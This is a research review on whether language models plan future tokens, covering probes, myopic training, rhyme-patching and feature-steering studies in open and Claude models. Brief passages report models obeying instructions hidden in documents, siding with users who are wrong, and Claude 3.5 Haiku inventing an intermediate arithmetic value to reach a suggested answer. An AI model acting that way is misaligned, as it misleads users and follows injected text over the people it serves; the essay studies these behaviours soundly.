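Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues write in *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning* (2026) that researchers cannot observe planning and mostly infer it by fitting models to people's choices. This method can only rank the models researchers thought to include. None of the models that Musial and colleagues chose in advance fitted their results, and they found the ones that did only afterwards. Kuperwajs and colleagues note that the two-step task can also miss planning, because someone who plans with wrong assumptions about the task may look model-free.

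Behavioural tests are better at ruling mechanisms out than at identifying the one in use. A rat that stops pressing a lever for spoiled food cannot be relying only on stored action values. Likewise, a person who changes route after learning of a broken link elsewhere cannot be relying only on an outdated M. But other mechanisms could still explain each result. Experimenters can rule out more of them with harder tests, such as giving a Sokoban network extra computing time or giving a game-playing network goals it was not trained on.

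The remaining candidates still differ in what they represent. In the two-step task, the four-line table needs only the last outcome, and the latent-state agent needs an estimate of which screen gives more reward. The planner needs a value for each screen and the links from A and B to the screens. If a researcher could swap those stored links and change nothing else, the planner's preference would reverse. The other two agents have no such links to swap. Akam and colleagues recommend using neural data where behaviour cannot separate the strategies. Neuroscientists have also intervened directly on the brain, by inactivating the hippocampus in rats performing a version of the task.

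## When information about the future appears inside a language model, and whether it is used

Researchers can record every activation of a language model while it writes, so they can look for a planned target directly and note at which word it appears. Psychologists studying rats inferred such targets from behaviour alone. But an early activation can also predict later words that the model has not planned. The text so far may make those words likely, or the next word and the later ones may depend on the same fact.

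### Reading later words from an early state

In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the coming text they could recover from a single position in GPT-J-6B, an open model with 28 layers. The model completes "Madison Square Garden is located in" with "New York City". They took the activations at "in" from one layer, patched them into an unrelated prompt, and checked whether the model still wrote "New York City". This worked best when they trained the unrelated prompt to draw out as much information as possible. With the trained prompt, they recovered the token after next more than 48% of the time, against 20.1% for a baseline built from counts of token pairs.

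The test was easier because the model received "New" before it had to produce "York", and because the team used only places where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly. Still, the activations clearly contained some information about later words. This signal was strongest in the middle layers, whereas the next token was easiest to read from the last layer.

Later researchers looked for information about the whole response. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the model's internal state at the end of a prompt, before it had written anything. The probes predicted better than chance how long the response would be, how many steps a solution would take, which animal would appear in a story and which option the model would choose after explaining its reasoning. They also did better than chance on a different dataset for the same task.

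Dong and colleagues count a successful probe as evidence of "response planning". *ParaScopes* (2025) uses a similar definition for whole paragraphs, and reports that decoding a small model's activations gives about as much information as seeing five or more tokens of the upcoming text. By that standard, the maze agent that follows a table of moves would also count as planning.

Hanna and Ameisen tested whether models use the information about the animal. They gave models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for a second sentence that introduced a new animal. In Llama 3 8B, a probe at the end of the prompt predicted which of four animals would appear, with an F1 score of 0.6 to 0.7 (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1). They then replaced the activations at that position, in every layer, with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. The model switched to the other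 prompt's animal in fewer than 10% of cases, and the animal usually did not change.

The probe had probably picked up a hint from the story's opening. A story that starts beside a pond makes a frog likely, and the model can use the word "pond" later, when it names an animal. The patch left the opening sentence intact, so it does not rule out a plan stored there, but it does show that the position where the probe succeeded had little effect on which animal the model named.

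Dong and colleagues also found that their probes became less accurate in the middle of a response and recovered towards the end. They suggest that models outline a response, attend to local wording, and then return to the outline. But they trained the probes on states from the end of the prompt, so accuracy may have dipped only because the model represents the same information differently once it is writing.

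### Stored for later or left behind

Later words may depend on an early state even if training never rewarded the model for preparing that state for later use. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) distinguishes two possibilities. In "pre-caching", the model computes something for the sake of a later token, though it does not help with the next one. In "breadcrumbs", what the model computes for the next token also happens to help with later ones. For example, to write "New" after "Madison Square Garden is located in", a model has to identify New York, which also gives it the information it needs to write "York".

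Pre-caching can arise because of how training assigns credit. At each position, a model computes a state and uses it to predict the next token. Later positions can read that state through attention, the mechanism that moves information forward through the text. When the model makes an error at a later position, training traces the error back through attention and adjusts how the model computed the earlier state. The total adjustment is

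Σᵢ Σⱼ≥ᵢ ∂ℓⱼ / ∂θᵢ

where ℓⱼ is the error at position j and θᵢ stands for the weights as the model uses them at position i. The terms with j = i improve the current prediction. Those with j > i reward the earlier state for being useful later, and only they can produce pre-caching.

Wu and colleagues removed the gradient terms with j > i, a method they call myopic training. Later positions can still read earlier states, but training no longer shapes those states to improve later predictions. If the model does just as well, the features it computes to predict the next token are also enough for later predictions, as the breadcrumbs hypothesis holds.

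The first experiment used a task that calls for pre-caching. A small network reads a series of random numbers. At most positions it only has to repeat the current number, but occasionally it must sum sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers. The easy method is to compute each sine when its number arrives and store it. With ordinary training the network did this, even when the sum was required at only 1% of positions and about 90% of the stored values were never needed. Its error on that version was 0.096, compared with 1.10 after myopic training and 1.26 for always answering zero.

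Natural language gave a different result. With a 124-million-parameter GPT-2, ordinary training reached a loss of 3.28 (lower is better) and myopic training 3.40. A version without access to earlier tokens scored 5.33, so the myopic model kept about 94% of the benefit of context without any incentive to prepare for later tokens. Wu and colleagues also trained larger models, of up to 2.8 billion parameters, and found that pre-caching mattered more as size increased. That comparison is less clean because these models started from weights already shaped by ordinary training.

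Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, add a third source of apparent foresight, which they call circuit sharing. A model uses the same weights at every position, so a feature learned because it is useful at one position will also appear at positions where it is not. In a network trained on Othello, both circuit sharing and pre-caching helped the network learn about squares that had no bearing on the next legal move. Next-move prediction itself did not measurably help it learn about these squares, and probes read them less accurately than squares that did matter. This helps explain the wrong squares that Vafa and colleagues found.

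Rofin and colleagues then examined Gemma 2 2B, an open language model. They removed one feature at a time and compared the effect on later predictions with the effect on the next one. They also fitted a linear map that predicts tokens up to five places ahead and measured how much it relied on each feature. The features the map relied on most tended to be those whose removal mainly affected the next prediction. Rofin and colleagues consider this strong evidence for breadcrumbs and against implicit planning.

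The first half of that conclusion is better supported than the second, because a by-product of next-token prediction can still be a plan. In Hanna and Ameisen's example, a representation of "accountant" makes the model write "an" as the next token. Myopic training would reward that representation, even though it stands for a future word and guides the current choice. The network that stores sines, by contrast, pre-caches without representing any future state. So whether training rewarded storage for later use is a separate question from whether the model plans.

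The size of the pre-caching effect is also unsettled. When Rofin and colleagues trained very small models on children's stories, myopic training raised the loss from 2.53 to 3.29, a far larger increase than in GPT-2. Part of the difference may come from the method, because Rofin and colleagues also stopped later errors from adjusting the weights that prepare earlier states for reading, which Wu and colleagues had left trainable. The task matters too. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that models trained on strings from an artificial grammar compute information mostly about the next few tokens, while models trained to find paths carry comparatively more about distant ones.

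### Rhyme information at the line break

Planning further ahead can help a model write a rhyming couplet, since the second line has to end with a word that rhymes with the first. Ma and Rui (2026) used couplets in *Where's the Plan?* to compare what a probe can read at a position with what the model uses there. They tested fourteen open models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, ranging from 0.6 billion to 70 billion parameters.

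The first test used ordinary text as a control. Probes became steadily less accurate as they predicted tokens further ahead in a model's output. At eight tokens ahead, they did no better than a baseline that used only how common each token was. This held at every layer of the three models in this test.

In the main experiment, each model completed couplets whose first lines came from another language model. The rhyming word came on average eight tokens after the line break, the distance at which the signal in ordinary text had vanished. Probes at the line break still predicted the rhyming word well, and did much better than probes placed after the model had begun the second line, even though the later probes were closer to the rhyme. If the model's state had simply accumulated information with each word, the later probes should have been more accurate.

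The advantage of the line break over the first word of the new line grew with model size. In Gemma-3, it rose from 11 percentage points at 1 billion parameters to 38 at 27 billion. In Qwen3 and Llama-3, it was indistinguishable from zero in the smaller models but clear in the largest model of each family.

This is about as strong as evidence from probes gets, but it can still be explained without planning. The state at the line break may contain the sound of the previous word merely because the model attends to that word. A probe that detects "fright" can then predict "night" even if the model has not selected a rhyme.

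Ma and Rui therefore patched the same position. They paired prompts such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" with versions ending in a word from another rhyme family, here "fear". They ran the "fright" prompt with activations from the "fear" run at one position and counted how often the second line rhymed with "fear". One patched completion ended in "someone would appear". They used five pairs and generated twenty completions for each patch.

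In Gemma-3-27B, the information about the rhyme moved from the last word of the first line to the line break. Patching the last word worked well in the early layers but had little effect after about layer 30. Over the same layers, patching the line break began to work, and at layer 33 it redirected the rhyme in 63% of completions (95% interval 48% to 78%). By then, the model was using the information at the line break rather than at the original word.

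No other model behaved like this. The table shows how often the rhyme changed when Ma and Rui patched every layer at one position.

| Model | Last word of first line | Line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

The line-break figure was at most 7% in the thirteen models other than Gemma-3-27B. These models seem to retrieve the rhyme from the first line when they produce the rhyming word. Successful patching at the first line's last word is weak evidence of planning, because it amounts to changing which word the model has read. A model that did not compute the rhyme until the end of the second line would respond in the same way.

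Ma and Rui also checked that the damage from patching was not producing the rhymes. When they replaced the activations at the last word with zeros, or with activations from an unrelated sentence about the weather, the other rhyme almost never appeared. Steering gave the same contrast between the largest models of each family, with rates of 85% to 95% at the line break in Gemma-3-27B.

They then traced how the rhyme reaches the line break in that model. Attention consists of many heads, each of which copies certain information from earlier positions. Patching any single head had no measurable effect, and neither did patching the two or three that attended most strongly to the rhyming word. Patching the top five together redirected 46% of completions. A stricter version changed only the information that travelled from the rhyming word through those five heads. It redirected 57% of completions,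 about 90% of the effect of replacing the whole state. Patching randomly chosen heads had no effect.

The estimates come from five pairs of prompts, and the rate at layer 33 varied from 40% to 90% between pairs. The failures in other models are also limited evidence, because each patch at the line break left the original rhyming word in place. If the line break held a copy of the rhyme information that mattered only when it agreed with that word, the copy would look unused. The patching results in those models rule out only that the line break controls the rhyme by itself.

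Even in Gemma-3-27B, the information at the line break may specify only a sound to match rather than a particular word. Lindsey and colleagues had earlier edited a specific planned word at the line break in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Ma and Rui counted rhymes but did not test whether the words leading up to the rhyme changed to fit it, as backward planning requires.

### Later behaviour and later story events

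Researchers have also looked for signs of broader future behaviour than the choice of a rhyme. In *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (2026), Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues studied six behaviours in four reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The behaviours included refusing a request, obeying instructions hidden in a document, and siding with a user who is in the wrong.

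The team cut each response after every sentence and had the model finish it ten times from each cut. They took the share of completions that showed the behaviour as its probability from that point on. Trivial changes in wording could shift this probability. In one example, the model complied with a request 70% of the time after opening with "Okay, so I need to" and 40% of the time after "Alright, so I need to".

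Probes on the activations at the end of each sentence predicted whether the behaviour was more likely than not to occur, with 64% to 91% accuracy depending on the model and behaviour. Probes trained only on final answers were much less accurate on the early reasoning. Recognising a refusal in finished text is apparently different from predicting one, so a probe trained on completed behaviour may miss early signs of it.

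Kortukov and colleagues used their probes to control the models without editing activations. At each step, the model proposed several sentences, and the system kept the one whose activations gave the probe's highest or lowest predicted probability. In a version of Llama 8B trained to reason, this lowered the rate of siding with a user who was in the wrong from 70% to 14%, or raised it to 94%.

These large effects show that the predictions were good, but not that the model used the information the probes extracted. Any accurate prediction method could be used to steer a model by choosing among its sentences, even a method based only on the text. The team compared its probes with random guesses and with always predicting the average, neither of which uses the reasoning so far.

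*Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2026) does include a comparison with the text. Four open models wrote 2,000 stories. Another language model marked 23,355 events in them and labelled each by whether something changed within a character, between characters or in the outside world. The study used probes at the end of each event to predict the types of later events.

For at least the next four events, the probes in all four models beat a baseline based on how common each event type was. Jung and colleagues then used a separate model to turn the same stretch of story into a list of numbers, and trained predictors on those numbers. The probes beat these predictors only for the next event. Most of the longer-range "lookahead" could therefore reflect what the story is about, since a story about a feud makes later quarrels likely.

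To test its influence, the team took the direction a probe used to predict that the next event would be social and added it to the model's activations throughout each story. In OLMo-3.1-32B, adding the direction fairly strongly raised the share of social events by 17 percentage points, and subtracting it lowered the share by 24. At twice that strength, the changes were 26 and 33 points, but some stories became repetitive or contained no events. The other types of event also became more or less common.

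Gemma 4 31B had the most readable event information of the four models, but steering it failed. At higher strengths, steering in either direction made social events rarer and much of the text incoherent. Steering worked in OLMo, but this does not show that the model normally chooses events this way. A constant push towards social content could fill a story with conversations and quarrels without changing any representation of the next event. Jung and colleagues say that their intervention does not establish that the direction plays a role in ordinary writing.

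### Controls that make early timing informative

A probe should have to beat a predictor that sees only the input. If it does, the model has already computed something that the simpler predictor has not. This comparison can never be final, because a model computes its activations from the text, so a good enough predictor could in principle match any probe using the text alone. Wu and colleagues avoided the problem in their artificial task by choosing a quantity, sin(10x), that a linear probe cannot compute from the number x. Since the probe found sin(10x) in the activations, the network must have computed it.

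Testing similar text without the constraint shows whether the signal depends on the need to look ahead. Ma and Rui's ordinary text is only a partial control, because it differs from couplets in subject and style as well as in rhyme. A closer control would keep the same first lines and ask for a second line that does not rhyme. If a probe at the line break could still identify the sound of the first line equally well, it would be detecting information about that line rather than a plan for the second.

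To test whether a model uses the information a probe finds, researchers should intervene at the same position and layer as the probe. Choosing between finished sentences, or intervening on every token of a story, changes too much to show what one early state does. If a patch there has no effect, researchers also need to change any other copies of the information before they conclude that the model ignores it. In the couplets, they could patch the last word while holding the line break fixed, then patch both together. If the second patch redirected more rhymes than the first, the line break would matter even in a model where patching it alone has no effect.

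## Editing the planned rhyme word in Claude 3.5 Haiku

If a model has already selected a particular rhyme word at the line break, and not just a sound, changing that word should also change the words that lead up to it. Lindsey and colleagues tested this in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model from 2024. They asked for a rhyming couplet and supplied the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model's most likely continuation was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

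The second line of a rhyming couplet has to make sense as well as rhyme. A model could improvise, writing a sensible line word by word and choosing a rhyme only at the end. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a plain-language account of the research, reports that the researchers expected to find this and had set out to show that the model did not plan.

### Tracing "rabbit" back to the line break

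Single units in a language model often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. The researchers used a simplified copy of the model in which 30 million features replace these units, and only a few features are active at a time. They labelled features by looking at the texts that activated them. For example, they labelled one feature "green" because it responds to that word in many contexts, including misspellings.

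For the carrot couplet, the researchers calculated how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the final word. They then dropped the weak contributions and grouped features with related meanings. The result is an attribution graph, a diagram of the steps that seem to lead from the prompt to the output.

In the graph, the path back from "rabbit" led to the line break. Features at the end of "grab it" activated features for rhyming sounds, which activated features for "rabbit" and "habit", all before the model had written any of the second line. The "rabbit" features then helped activate other features, just before the last word, that make the model write "rabbit".

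Because the graph describes the simplified copy, Lindsey and colleagues treated it as a hypothesis and tested it by editing the original model.

### What each edit rules out

When the team suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". The features therefore affected what the model wrote and were not just an unused by-product of reading about carrots. The researchers had not promoted "habit", which was already active as the other candidate.

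The researchers also injected a "green" feature, which they had found in a separate poem. The model then wrote a line ending in "green", although "green" does not rhyme with "grab it". If the model had chosen its last word only by searching for a rhyme at the end of the line, it would still have rhymed. In each experiment, the model rewrote the whole second line, and the researchers estimated the probability of each ending from 500 samples.

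The researchers suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and added "green" at one token at a time, then measured how each edit changed the probability of the final word. Only the edit at the line break had an effect, even though other tokens were closer to the end of the line.

The researchers then examined the word "like", which comes three words before "rabbit". In its attribution graph, the "rabbit" features at the line break helped activate features associated with comparisons such as "like a". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model replaced "like" with wording that suited "habit". The planned word therefore influenced the words leading up to it, which is backward planning.

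Finally, the team injected "rabbit" and "green" in a random sample of 25 poems. The model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. The table shows some of the lines the researchers present as successes.

| First line | Second line with "rabbit" injected | Second line with "green" injected |
|---|---|---|
| The silver moon casts its gentle light, | Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit. | Upon the meadow's verdant green. |
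| The clouds are gray, the raindrops fall, | Soft and slow like a timid hare. | And all the world is wet and green. |
| There once was a bot named Claude, | Who loved to chat like a rabbit. | who tried to be helpful and green. |

Without an edit, the model followed the moon line with "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "rabbit" injected, it kept "Illuminating" but wrote a new phrase that leads to an animal. The lines about the bot are grammatical but make little sense. One line ends in "hare", so the "rabbit" feature may represent the animal more than the exact word.

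### How much planning this shows

The evidence for early timing is better here than in most probe studies, because the edits worked at the same position where the researchers found the features. The evidence for a coherent change is even stronger, because when the edit suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a new line that led to "habit", and the wording changed well before the rhyme.

The evidence only partly supports counterfactual consistency. The 25 poems are a reasonable start, but the researchers injected only two words, and the 70% figure reflects only how the lines ended, not how often the earlier words prepared for the new ending. It also does not show how often the model plans without intervention, because a model might be able to use a planned word that researchers supply even if it does not normally choose one itself.

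The experiments did not test novel goals. "Rabbit" and "green" were new endings for these poems, but both are common words that the model must have seen at the end of many lines. A harder test would teach the model the meaning of an invented word it had never seen in a poem, then inject that word as the planned rhyme.

Learned rules could explain much of this. One rule might link a carrot and the sound of "grab it" to "rabbit", and another might link a planned animal to "like a". Such rules would resemble the enlarged maze table, in which a stored goal selects the moves. The model would still be using a representation of a later word to choose an earlier one, so it would meet both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions. The experiments count against rules that use only the text so far, but not against rules that take a planned word as input.

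Bush and colleagues also require an agent to evaluate its plans by predicting their consequences. Lindsey and colleagues argue that the model considers several alternatives, since "rabbit" and "habit" are active together. But the model could favor "rabbit" because the first line mentions a carrot, without predicting the line that each word would lead to. The "green" result gives no sign of evaluation either, since the model kept an ending that broke the rhyme. The edit may have bypassed a check that normally happens earlier, so the result does not show that the model never evaluates its plans.

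The same study found Claude 3.5 Haiku working backwards in arithmetic. When a prompt combined a hard problem with a suggested answer, the model sometimes made up an intermediate value that would lead to that answer. The prompt supplied the target, so the model did not have to choose one, but the target still shaped the steps leading to it.

### Selected examples and incomplete tools

Lindsey and colleagues describe their examples as success cases and a biased sample. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. Either their 30 million features don't include some planned words, or the model doesn't always plan. The experiments cannot distinguish between these explanations, so they don't establish how often the model plans.

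The method also doesn't explain the model's attention. The simplified copy reuses the original model's attention patterns, so the graph can show that "rabbit" at the line break contributes to the last word, but not why the model attends to the line break when it writes that word. This gap matters less for the edits, because the researchers made them in the original model and observed what it wrote.

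Outside researchers cannot repeat the edits because Anthropic has not released the model's weights. *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) calls the work qualitative and proposes much simpler tests. Ma and Rui have found mixed results in open models so far.

### Whether strong steering could explain the results

Steering can push activations far outside their normal range. Strong enough steering towards "green" might make a model mention green things regardless of the task, and a line ending in "green" would then be weak evidence of planning.

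The suppression experiment largely avoids this problem because the team added nothing that represented "habit". Suppressing "rabbit" could have led to any other ending, or to nonsense, but the model produced "habit", the other candidate in the graph.

The position control helps rule out the possibility that injecting the "green" feature simply made the model more likely to write "green". If it did, adding the feature just before the last word should have worked at least as well as adding it at the line break, but it had no effect in the later position. Lindsey and colleagues show this control for only one couplet, however, and measured only the final word. They also report that the model often stores important information at line breaks and punctuation marks, so the line break may be an effective place to inject a topic as well as a plan.

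The rewritten lines suggest that the injection did more than change the poem's topic. If it had only shifted the topic to green things, the model could easily have mentioned a "green meadow" halfway through a line. Instead, it wrote "the meadow's verdant green", with the injected word at the end. It ended lines with the injected word in 70% of cases.

The position control and the rewritten lines are good evidence that the injected feature acts as an ending for the next line, but they don't show that the model normally represents endings that strongly. A useful further control would be to inject "green" at a line break in ordinary prose. If the next line still ended in "green" as often as it does in verse, the effect would have little to do with planning a rhyme.

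### Planned words in newer Claude models

Anthropic researchers have since looked for planned rhymes in two larger models. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) studied the carrot couplet again, this time with Claude Opus 4.6. They trained one copy of the model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from that description. They rewarded the first copy for descriptions that let the second rebuild the activation accurately.

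The description at the line break mentioned a rabbit as the likely ending. The team changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description, then converted both versions back into activations. They added the difference between the two to the model's activations at the line break only. When the added difference was large enough, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. One new line was "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse".

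This is weaker evidence than the Haiku experiments. The edit succeeded only about half the time, and some lines were incoherent, such as one that ended "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the edited description contained the word "mouse", so the edit may simply have promoted that word. The descriptions can also include invented details. The language model that writes them could infer "rabbit" from traces of "carrot" and "grab it". Opus 4.6 may also have seen the couplet in training, because it had been public since March 2025.

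The team also replaced the whole activation at the line break with one rebuilt from the edited description. This did not change what Opus 4.6 wrote, but it consistently produced "mouse" in Claude 3.5 Haiku at the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had located the plan. The Haiku result therefore also holds with a different way of constructing the edit. The replacement may have had no effect in Opus 4.6 because the plan matters more at another layer, because it is spread over several tokens, or because the rebuilt activation is too inaccurate.

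Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, studied Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a tool they call the Jacobian lens. For each word in the model's vocabulary, it finds a direction in the activations that makes the model more likely to say that word, immediately or later. The researchers average this effect over a thousand texts so that the direction does not depend on any one context.

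Given the line "The soldier marched into the night", Sonnet 4.5 wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight". The lens detected "fight" at the start of the second line. The team then swapped the strengths of the "fight" and "light" directions and left the rest of the activations unchanged. The line now ended in "morning light". If the swap had simply pushed the model to say "light", that word should have come straight after "the", but the model first wrote "morning", which leads up to it.

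This looks like backward planning, but "morning light" is a stock phrase, so a learned link between the two words would be enough to produce it. The researchers also made the swap at every token, so it was still active when the model chose "morning", and the result cannot show that a plan at the line break controlled that choice. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the research, says such a swap changes the whole line, but in this example only the last two words changed.

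The researchers also tested how well different tools could read planned rhymes from line breaks across a set of poems. The Jacobian lens did much better than a tool trained to match the model's next-token predictions, which recovered almost none. The lens's readings are therefore unlikely to be just predictions of the next word.

In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active lens directions at each token, except those for words the model was about to write. Under the heaviest version of this ablation, Sonnet 4.5 wrote much worse sonnets than the smaller Haiku 4.5, but its ability to classify the sentiment of a text barely changed. Translation and summarising also suffered, so the sonnets may have got worse because the ablation disrupted the model's handling of their subject as well as their rhymes.

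## Whether the words before the rhyme adapt to it: tests on open models

Lindsey and colleagues showed a few lines in which Claude 3.5 Haiku adapted the words before the rhyme to an edited rhyme, but they did not count how often this happens. Researchers have since run similar tests on many more lines with open models. Their conclusions range from improvisation to universal planning, partly because they measured different things.

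### A strict test on a couplet and on code

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, gave the carrot couplet and a set of programming tasks to Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. They split its activations into features and looked for any that favoured a token the model would write later. Such a feature counted as planning only if subtracting it at an earlier position did three things:

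- changed the next token;
- changed at least one token between that one and the target;
- removed the target from the output.

The team classified a feature as improvisation if it mattered only immediately before the model wrote the target. The team did not classify cases where the target was already in the prompt or the edit produced nonsense.

The instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B completed the couplet with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." No feature met the conditions for planning. Features for "habit" affected the output only at the last word, where the model combined features for sounds with features for compulsion, a theme that fit "had to grab it" in the first line. The model apparently found a suitable rhyme without preparing for it.

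The programming tasks gave mixed results. In one, the model had to sort a list of pairs such as ("Maths", 97) by their second value. It wrote:

`return sorted(marks, key=lambda x: x[1])`

Python counts from 0, so `x[1]` means the second value. After `sorted(marks`, the model can write either a comma, which leaves room for a sorting rule, or a closing bracket, which ends the instruction. A feature active on the word "sorted" favoured "1" eleven tokens before the model wrote it. When the team subtracted this feature, the model closed the bracket and never wrote "1". The shortened code sorts by the first value, so it fails the task.

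This meets all three conditions, but the first change almost guarantees the other two, because a closed bracket leaves nowhere to put the "1". The feature might represent only the need for some sorting rule. The team could check this by inserting the comma by hand while keeping the feature suppressed, then seeing whether the model still writes "1". The feature also appeared in the model's first layer, so it may reflect a learned link between "sorted" and a very common piece of code.

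Nainani and colleagues examined 60 tasks that the model solved. They classified 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation, and reached no verdict on the other 36. The base version of the model, which had no instruction training, solved all 11 improvised tasks but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. In one failure, the base model had features for both the correct formula and a wrong one with a minus sign. Suppressing the minus-sign features led it to the correct formula. The researchers concluded that instruction training helps a model choose between plans but does not create the ability to plan.

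### Steering rhymes in 23 models

Maar and colleagues call implicit planning a universal mechanism, present even in models with 1 billion parameters. They tested 23 open Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with up to 32 billion parameters. Their data covered ten rhyme families, such as "-ing" and "-ight", with 85 lines for computing the edits and 20 for testing them.

To move a rhyme from "-ing" to "-ight", they computed the steering vector

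s = 1.5 × (mean of h over "-ight" lines − mean of h over "-ing" lines)

where h is the activations at one layer and one token, either the last word of the first line or the line break after it. They then added s to the activations at that token only. In most models, the new rhyme appeared about as often as the model normally managed to rhyme at all.

In one example, the first line was "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing". Without steering, Gemma-2-9B continued "Soaring above where true joy will sing". With steering towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

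The team used a regeneration test to measure whether the earlier words had adapted to the rhyme. They removed the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model predict that word again. In this example, the model would see only "Soaring above bathed in a golden". It no longer has anything to rhyme with, so if it predicts "light", it must be doing so based on the remaining words.

In all 23 models, unsteered lines led back to their original rhyme family more often than chance, which the team estimated from how often other rhyme families appeared. Steered lines led to the new family about as often as unsteered lines led to the original one.

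A shared topic could produce part of this result. First lines that end in "night" are often about darkness, so the second line is likely to be about darkness too and may well end in "light" even if the model never planned it. Steering does not remove this problem, because an average over "-ight" lines captures their common topics as well as their sound.

The test also doesn't show how early the preparation began. In another example, steering changed "And stood for years, enduring every trick" to "And stood for years, enduring sun and rain". The first five words stayed the same, so the model may have prepared only a short closing phrase.

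The mechanism in Gemma-2-9B fits this explanation. In four couplets, two attention heads accounted for 59% to 93% of the steering effect at the point where the lines diverged. These heads attended to the end of the first line throughout the second line, but they usually influenced the model's predictions only near the end of the second line.

The models also seem to represent a sound more strongly than a particular word. When Maar and colleagues tried to steer between "night" and "light", which rhyme, they changed the probability of either word by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma-2-9B and 50 in Gemma-3-27B.

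### Choosing "an" because of "accountant"

Grammar provides a cleaner test of backward planning, because the choice between "a" and "an" depends on the next word. Hanna and Ameisen gave Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters 458 descriptions of professions and objects, such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The largest model wrote "an" in over 80% of the cases that required it, while the two smallest always wrote "a".

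Small models sometimes failed even when they could work out the answer. In a second task, the prompt described some animals, said how many had left, and ended with "Now, there". Small models could do the subtraction but did not use the answer to choose the verb, so they wrote phrases such as "there are 1 dog".

Features for "accountant" were already active before Qwen-3 14B wrote the article. Across the models, setting such features to zero made "an" less likely when the model had been right. Multiplying them by five made "an" much more likely when it had been wrong, but boosting random features did not help. Neither edit did much when the correct article was "a", which the models tend to write by default.

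The "accountant" feature might also favour "an" directly, because its direction in the activations resembles the one for "an". To test this, Hanna and Ameisen repeated the edits while holding the model's other features at their original values, which blocked indirect effects such as "accountant" activating a separate feature that favours "an". The edits then had much less effect, and boosting hurt as often as it helped. Most of the original effect must therefore have passed through other features.

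A model would also not need to plan if it treated "an accountant" as a single long word. The verb task counts against this explanation, since a model is much less likely to treat "is 1 dog left" as a single unit.

The researchers also tested Chinese, where a noun after a number needs a measure word that matches it, like "head" in "four head of cattle". They took ten sentences and swapped the features representing the planned nouns between them in every combination. The share of swaps that produced the new noun's measure word generally rose with model size, from 20% to 52%. Holding the other features fixed roughly halved the effect. This test comes closer to counterfactual consistency than editing a single noun does, but about half of the swaps failed even in the best case.

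### Couplets in the Qwen-3 models

The words "an" and "is" come immediately before the planned word, so these tasks show planning over a very short distance. To test planning over a longer distance, Hanna and Ameisen used 985 first lines of couplets. Qwen-3 14B produced a perfect rhyme for about 60% of them.

The larger models seemed to start most second lines with little planning. Near the end of the line, features that mark that it is about to end made the model attend back to the first line and retrieve its rhyme sound. Boosting these features early in the second line made all but the smallest model produce a rhyme more than two words too soon.

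To change the rhyme, Hanna and Ameisen multiplied the original rhyme features at the end of the first line by −3 and added the rhyme features of another couplet at seven times their usual strength. The larger models switched to the new rhyme in about 40% of cases, and Hanna and Ameisen count these switches as forward planning.

The test for backward planning compared the original second line with the one written under steering. With the last word of each line removed, the model was steered towards the new rhyme and completed both lines. If steering had adapted the earlier words to the new rhyme, the model should have produced that rhyme more often when completing the steered line. It produced the rhyme about equally often for both lines. The success rate was only about 40%, so there was plenty of room for improvement.

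The steering still changed the wording. In the 8-billion and 14-billion-parameter models, steered lines diverged from the originals earlier than lines the researchers resampled at random. A change in the words before a target therefore does not by itself show that those words lead to it.

Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, gives a more extreme example. He injected features for a word into Gemma-2-2B at the line break, hoping to make the next line rhyme with that word. The injected word became the first word of the line in 703 of 720 samples, but the ending generally did not change to rhyme with it. A typical line was "Around the beach he soon found out", where "around" was the injected word and "out" fits the original rhyme.

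Hanna and Ameisen found hints of planning over short phrases. Some Qwen-3 features favoured a specific word shortly before the model wrote it, such as "night" in "in the night". The researchers boosted features like these while the models continued children's stories. Qwen-3 14B sometimes produced suitable phrases, such as "recurring dream" when the target word was "dream". But only about 10% of its outputs made sense, contained the target word and had wording that prepared for it.

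### Whether the edit changes a plan or the prompt

Steering at the last word of the first line, like patching there, may only change which word the model represents as the end of that line. If so, the new rhyme is not evidence of a plan, and steered lines should do as well as ordinary ones in the regeneration test, as they do.

Good evidence supports this deflationary reading. Maar and colleagues could steer every model at the last word, typically in the early layers, where the activations still largely reflect the word itself. In one of Ma and Rui's examples, replacing the first-layer activations for "dark" with those for "night" produced a line ending in "a strange and eerie light", but a patch that early does little more than replace the word.

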